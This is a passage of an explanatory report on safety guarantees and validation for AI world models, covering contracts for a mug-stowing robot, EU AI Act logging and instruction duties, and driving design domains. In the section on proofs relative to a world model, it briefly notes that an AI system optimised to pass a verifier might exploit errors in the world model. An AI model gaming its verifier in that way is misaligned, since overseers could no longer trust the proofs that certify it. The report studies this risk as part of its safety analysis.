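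Averaged over five models, workflows that passed the check before running solved 58% of a set of hard software tasks, and those that failed it solved 43%. Each group had only three workflows, so other differences between them could account for part of the gap. There is more direct evidence from one workflow in which the check showed that steps could not access information from earlier steps. Fixing this raised the workflow's score with GPT-5.2 from 52% to 62%.

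All this depends on the lists being right. Wang and colleagues reviewed them by hand and found errors in 36 of the 1,460 facts, which is only 2.5% but averages three per workflow. Most made a condition too lenient, and correcting the errors changed none of the verdicts. Whole specifications are much harder to get right. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into PDDL, a standard planning language, had the correct meaning. They regard writing the specification as the bottleneck for the whole field.

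### Proofs relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes three components for giving advanced AI systems guarantees of this kind. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

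The main argument for this approach is that a proof can cover every course of events the model allows, including rare combinations of failures, while testing covers only the situations somebody tried. Other people can also check the proof without understanding how the AI system works.

The obvious objection is that the world model is the weak point. By the transfer rule, a proof about a bad model establishes nothing about the world. For example, a model trained on recordings of the office staff could be used to prove, without any error in logic, that the robot will open at least 98% of the drawers it pulls, even though half of them are locked. An AI system optimised to pass the verifier might also find and exploit the model's errors, as planners do. An adequate model of everything an advanced system could affect would also be far harder to build than a model of an aircraft with three positions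 and three headings.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes to measure the model's error continually and make it part of the proof. The verifier would certify both that the agent meets its specification in the model and how closely the model matches the environment. Current methods for estimating this error are conservative, and they often assume that the data never change or that the agent has already explored every state. Delgrange therefore wants certificates that the system updates as it gathers data. For example, a warehouse robot trained mostly in the main corridor might find a shortcut that its model predicts is safe but that forklifts use. The verifier would treat the shortcut as uncertified, and the estimated error would limit how far ahead the robot could plan. A further safeguard is to keep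 every model that fits the data and accept a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them.

The paper sets out a research programme and has no experiments. Its answer works well for the shortcut, because the robot's records show that it has rarely been there. It works less well for the robot that moves from the homes to the office, because that robot's estimated error stays low until its pulls start to fail.

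A proof must include the assumptions it depends on. If the certificate lists "at least 98% of the drawers here are unlocked" as an assumption, an office manager can test it by trying ten drawers at random. If half the drawers were locked, the chance that all ten would open would be less than one in a thousand. This helps only with assumptions that somebody has written down and that people can test before relying on the system.

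### A contract for the mug and the drawer

A developer could write the following contract for the mug robot and add it to any documentation the law requires. The figures are invented. The contract covers one robot in one office, with one version of its world model and planner.

| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| Predicted state | The mug is inside the top drawer, and the drawer is open by less than 5 millimetres |
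| Horizon | 40 model steps of 1.5 seconds, or 60 seconds in total |
| Guarantee | If every assumption holds, the robot reaches the predicted state within the horizon in at least 95% of runs |
| Evidence for the guarantee | 59 successes in 59 real trials in which people had checked the assumptions |

If the true success rate were below 95%, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be less than 5%. The trials therefore support the guarantee with 95% confidence, but only for runs in which the assumptions hold. Each assumption has its own evidence, a monitor, and a fallback for when the monitor detects a problem.

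| Assumption | Evidence | Monitor | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drawer is unlocked | None in advance, since half the drawers are locked | A gentle tug before the robot picks up the mug | Leave the mug on the table and ask for the key |
| The mug fits, with its handle | The drawer is 120 millimetres deep inside, and the office's mugs are at most 110 millimetres tall | A camera measurement of the mug | Try a deeper drawer |
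| The drawer moves as the model predicts, to within 10 millimetres | Predictions and outcomes from the 59 trials | A comparison of the predicted and measured opening after each pull | Stop pulling and replan from the measured position |
| The grip holds | The gripper's rated load and 200 test lifts | Force sensors in the fingers | Lower the mug to the table and grasp it again, once |
| Nobody moves the mug or fills the drawer | The office is usually empty after seven in the evening | A camera that detects people within a metre | Stop, wait until they leave, then look again |
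| The object is the mug and is within 10 millimetres of its estimated position | 500 labelled images taken in this office | A comparison of two cameras, and a light meter | Turn on the lamp and look again, then ask a person |

The fallbacks need their own contract, because this one guarantees nothing once an assumption has failed. A robot that dropped the mug whenever somebody came near would still satisfy this first contract. The second contract should assume as little as possible. For example, it could guarantee that the robot will stop within half a second and keep hold of the mug, provided the arm has power and its joint sensors work.

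Some assumptions have no useful monitor, so people have to deal with them in other ways.

| Assumption | Why the robot can't monitor it | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at the back of the drawer will jam it | The camera can't see there, and resistance reveals the jam only after the mug is inside | Inspect the drawer every week and use unbreakable mugs |
| Future runs will resemble the trials | The difference may involve something that no sensor records | Repeat some trials every month and after any change to the robot or the office |
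| The monitors work | One cause can mislead both cameras, such as a glass mug | Test the monitors with deliberate faults, such as a locked drawer |
| The list of assumptions is complete | The robot can't check a condition that nobody has written down | Investigate failures in which every listed assumption seemed to hold |

A record of predictions and outcomes, like the one *DreamLedger* keeps, can show that the list is probably incomplete. The guarantee allows up to 5% of runs to fail even when every assumption holds, so a single unexplained failure is weak evidence. But if the robot failed in four of 20 runs with no warning from any monitor, the guarantee would be hard to believe, because a robot with a 95% success rate would fail at least that often less than 2% of the time. The developer would then have to withdraw the guarantee while looking for a faulty monitor, an inaccurate model or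 a missing condition.

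## What laws and standards require developers to state

The EU's AI Act and the rules for automated driving require developers to describe the conditions in which a system works. They don't require a contract like the one for the mug robot, which states what a particular prediction depends on.

### Instructions and logs under the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. Article 13, in the European Commission's current text, requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy deployers can expect, and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that accuracy. They must also describe circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental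 rights.

If the mug robot counted as high-risk, its instructions would have to include part of its contract. The provider would have to mention locked drawers, for example, because they are a foreseeable circumstance that affects how often the robot succeeds. LeWorldModel's testers found that a new background colour makes most plans fail. A provider that had found the same problem would have to report it, but one that had never run the test could argue that the problem was neither known nor foreseeable. Article 13 on its own gives providers little reason to look for such conditions. It also applies to the system as a whole, so a provider could comply even if the robot never attached a condition to a plan.

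Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the database searched. It does not specify which events a robot must record.

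According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, but these entries miss failures in how people delegate work to an AI system and oversee it. The list also omits the prediction behind an action, which *DreamLedger* records.

### Postponed dates and a separate route for robots

Neither duty applies as of December 2026. In July, the European Union postponed both through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

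| Type of high-risk system | Source of the duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | Articles 12 and 13 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | Articles 12 and 13 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Requirements that the Commission must add to the EU's Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

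If a provider has sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A robot's exemption may depend on whether retraining its world model counts as a significant change.

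The last row of the table matters most for robots. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act where Articles 12 and 13 do not apply directly. The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those articles. Until it does, robot makers can't know exactly what they will have to state.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), software that only adds convenience or improves performance doesn't count unless its failure would endanger people. A planner that moves a heavy robot arm beside office staff could therefore count as a safety component, though one that tidies mugs in an empty room might not.

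### Operational design domains

In automated driving, the developer has to declare the conditions under which the vehicle may drive itself, called its operational design domain (ODD). A manufacturer might declare main roads in one city, in daylight, with no more than light rain, at speeds up to 50 kilometres per hour. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article by the law firm Sidley, describes the ODD as a central part of the draft UN rules on automated driving. In a draft application form from the European Commission (2021), the manufacturer would also list the areas where it had checked that the vehicle complies with local traffic rules.

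Software can check many of these conditions during a journey, using a map, a rain sensor and the speedometer. If the rain becomes too heavy, the system is usually designed to hand control to a driver or, if there is none, to bring the vehicle to a safe state, such as a stop at the roadside. A 2026 amendment to the draft UN regulation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), calls this kind of response "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". It plays the same role as the fallbacks in the mug robot's contract.

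Manufacturers don't yet have to describe these conditions in a common vocabulary, so two of them could mean different things by "light rain". Butcher (2022) reported in *Autonomous vehicle safety standard defines operational design domain for AVs* that the German standards body ASAM and researchers at the University of Warwick had developed a definition of an operational design domain (ODD). But GlobalAutoRegs still lists a taxonomy for describing ODDs among the matters the original UN rules did not address.

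### Stopping on a wet road

An operational design domain (ODD) describes a vehicle's surroundings and how the vehicle may drive in them. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, an issue brief for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), describes a world model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. This example raises the question of whether an ODD can also express a condition on a predicted state.

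Suppose a vehicle with such a model is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour in light rain, 20 metres from a pedestrian crossing. The planned future state is "the vehicle is at rest before the crossing". If the vehicle brakes at once, the distance it needs is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the friction between the tyres and the road. The figures below are invented but realistic.

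| | Friction | Braking distance | Where the vehicle stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's prediction | 0.6 | 16.4 m | 3.6 m before the crossing |
| Real road | 0.4 | 24.6 m | 4.6 m past the start of the crossing |

The vehicle reached the crossing at about 22 kilometres per hour. The road, weather and speed were all within the declared operational design domain (ODD), so nothing triggered a fallback.

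For this plan to work, the friction must be at least 0.49. The manufacturer could add a friction limit to the ODD, but the right limit depends on the plan. With 30 metres to the crossing, 0.33 would be enough. A fixed limit of 0.49 would keep the vehicle off roads where it could stop safely by braking earlier, and a fixed limit of 0.33 would allow this plan on roads where it fails.

The manufacturer could instead promise that the vehicle will always drive slowly enough to stop in the available distance on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, which here would mean about 45 kilometres per hour. This does express a condition on the predicted state, but it is a guarantee about the vehicle's plans, like those in an assume-guarantee contract, whereas an operational design domain (ODD) describes the vehicle's surroundings. An ODD can therefore include a condition that is the same for every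 plan, such as "no snow", but it is poorly suited to one that depends on the plan. It also can't show that the model's predicted braking distance is accurate.

Testing the vehicle inside the same world model would miss the problem, because the simulated vehicle would stop in time. Zhang and colleagues warn that a high score in such a test reflects the model's error. Driving rules already address part of this risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes principles for assessing whether simulation tools are credible enough to use as evidence, and GlobalAutoRegs describes UN rules that combine virtual tests with track and real-road tests.

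### Whether the learned environment is valid

The HAI brief argues that AI policy has concentrated on what systems generate and what they may do. World models also raise the question of whether the learned environment matches reality closely enough for its intended use. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark lets policymakers judge this adequately in safety-critical settings. For example, VBench measures the visual quality of videos, and VideoPhy and PhyGenBench test whether generated videos agree with common sense about physics, but none of them shows whether a particular vehicle will stop on a particular wet road.

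Realistic images can't replace such evidence. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) cites a study of video models in which visual realism and physical understanding were essentially uncorrelated. HAI receives funding from Nvidia and Google, and Fei-Fei Li, one of the brief's writers, runs World Labs. These interests are a reason to read the brief's caution about regulation critically, but they don't obviously favour its finding that the available tests are inadequate.

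The brief also recommends a time-stamped record of what a system perceived, the state it inferred and the action it took. In the wet-road case, this record would contain the speed, the distance to the crossing and the moment of braking, but not the predicted stopping point. Without that prediction, investigators couldn't tell whether the world model had wrongly predicted a safe stop or the planner had braked too late despite a correct prediction.

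Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* adds the versions of the model and simulator to this record, along with human interventions and decisions by safety software. With the right version and the original inputs, investigators could rerun the model and recover the prediction, or a distribution of predictions if the model's output is random. Storing the prediction would be simpler and would not require keeping old models available.

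The law school's framework, the AI Life Cycle Core Principles, ties validation to a model's intended use instead of its type. The duty to validate applies once a system's outputs control machinery, inform a safety decision or help justify a certificate that others rely on. A video model would not need this validation for concept art, but would need it before a manufacturer used it to test brakes. This avoids sorting models into categories, which Zhang and colleagues expect developers to game or outgrow. The framework has no legal force, but answering some of its questions, such as where the learned environment stops being reliable and what the system does at that point, would come close to stating validity conditions.

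A world model that predicts well may still not support a safety claim. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, a University of York post (Zou, 2026), defines safety assurance as building justified confidence that a system will operate acceptably safely in its intended context. This requires engineers to reason about assumptions, operating limits and causes, which are usually outside the world model.

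Zou gives the example of a model that learns an association between poor visibility and collisions. Engineers also need to know how worse visibility affects safety, which is a causal question. Suppose the drivers in the training data slow down enough in fog to have few collisions. A model could predict their safety record accurately and still understate the danger of driving through fog at normal speed. The recordings of office staff who knew which drawers were locked have the same problem. Zou proposes "structural causal world models" as a remedy, but the post only announces them and reports no tests.

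### Validation before use

The law school's framework requires a learned environment to be validated before anyone relies on it. Errors in the environment can pass unnoticed into every system trained in it and every certificate based on it. If regulators wait for failures, the first evidence of a wrong braking distance could be an injured pedestrian. Existing rules may not catch the error earlier. Tran points out that a US defence manual on testing AI-enabled systems doesn't cover whether the simulated world a system trained in is trustworthy.

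The main objection to compulsory testing is that nobody yet knows which test to require. A model that produces convincing videos but predicts braking distances wrongly could pass an inadequate benchmark and be certified. Zhang and colleagues call a rigid rulebook "premature and ill-conceived", and the law school agrees that it would be premature. Tran suggests that regulators may come to rely more on monitoring, recalls and liability, because some flaws in latent models may become visible only when a robot or vehicle acts on a prediction. The AI Act also gives reason for caution about deadlines, since the EU set a date before the standards were ready and then had to postpone the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months.

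These positions are compatible if a law requires evidence before use but doesn't prescribe a single test. The UN driving rules take this approach. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that they were adopted in June 2026. Manufacturers must present a safety case, an organised argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, an official calls the rules a beginning and expects operational experience to be the true test.

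The weakness of a safety case is that the manufacturer chooses much of the evidence. A public agency buying driverless shuttles may have to rely on the seller's simulator, which could include only conditions the shuttle handles well. Zhang and colleagues therefore want independent evaluators to define the test conditions as well as run the tests.

Until better methods exist, the HAI brief recommends rigorous field testing, which can be expensive when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 10,000 fails, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 independent runs without a failure under representative conditions. Simulation can supply that many runs, but they are useful evidence only if the simulator is accurate.

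Checking one stated condition can take much less work. In the wet-road example, the predicted braking distance is wrong by about 8 metres, which a few braking tests on a wet track with the same friction would reveal. Regulators could require such tests for known, safety-critical conditions now, without waiting for a general benchmark for world models.
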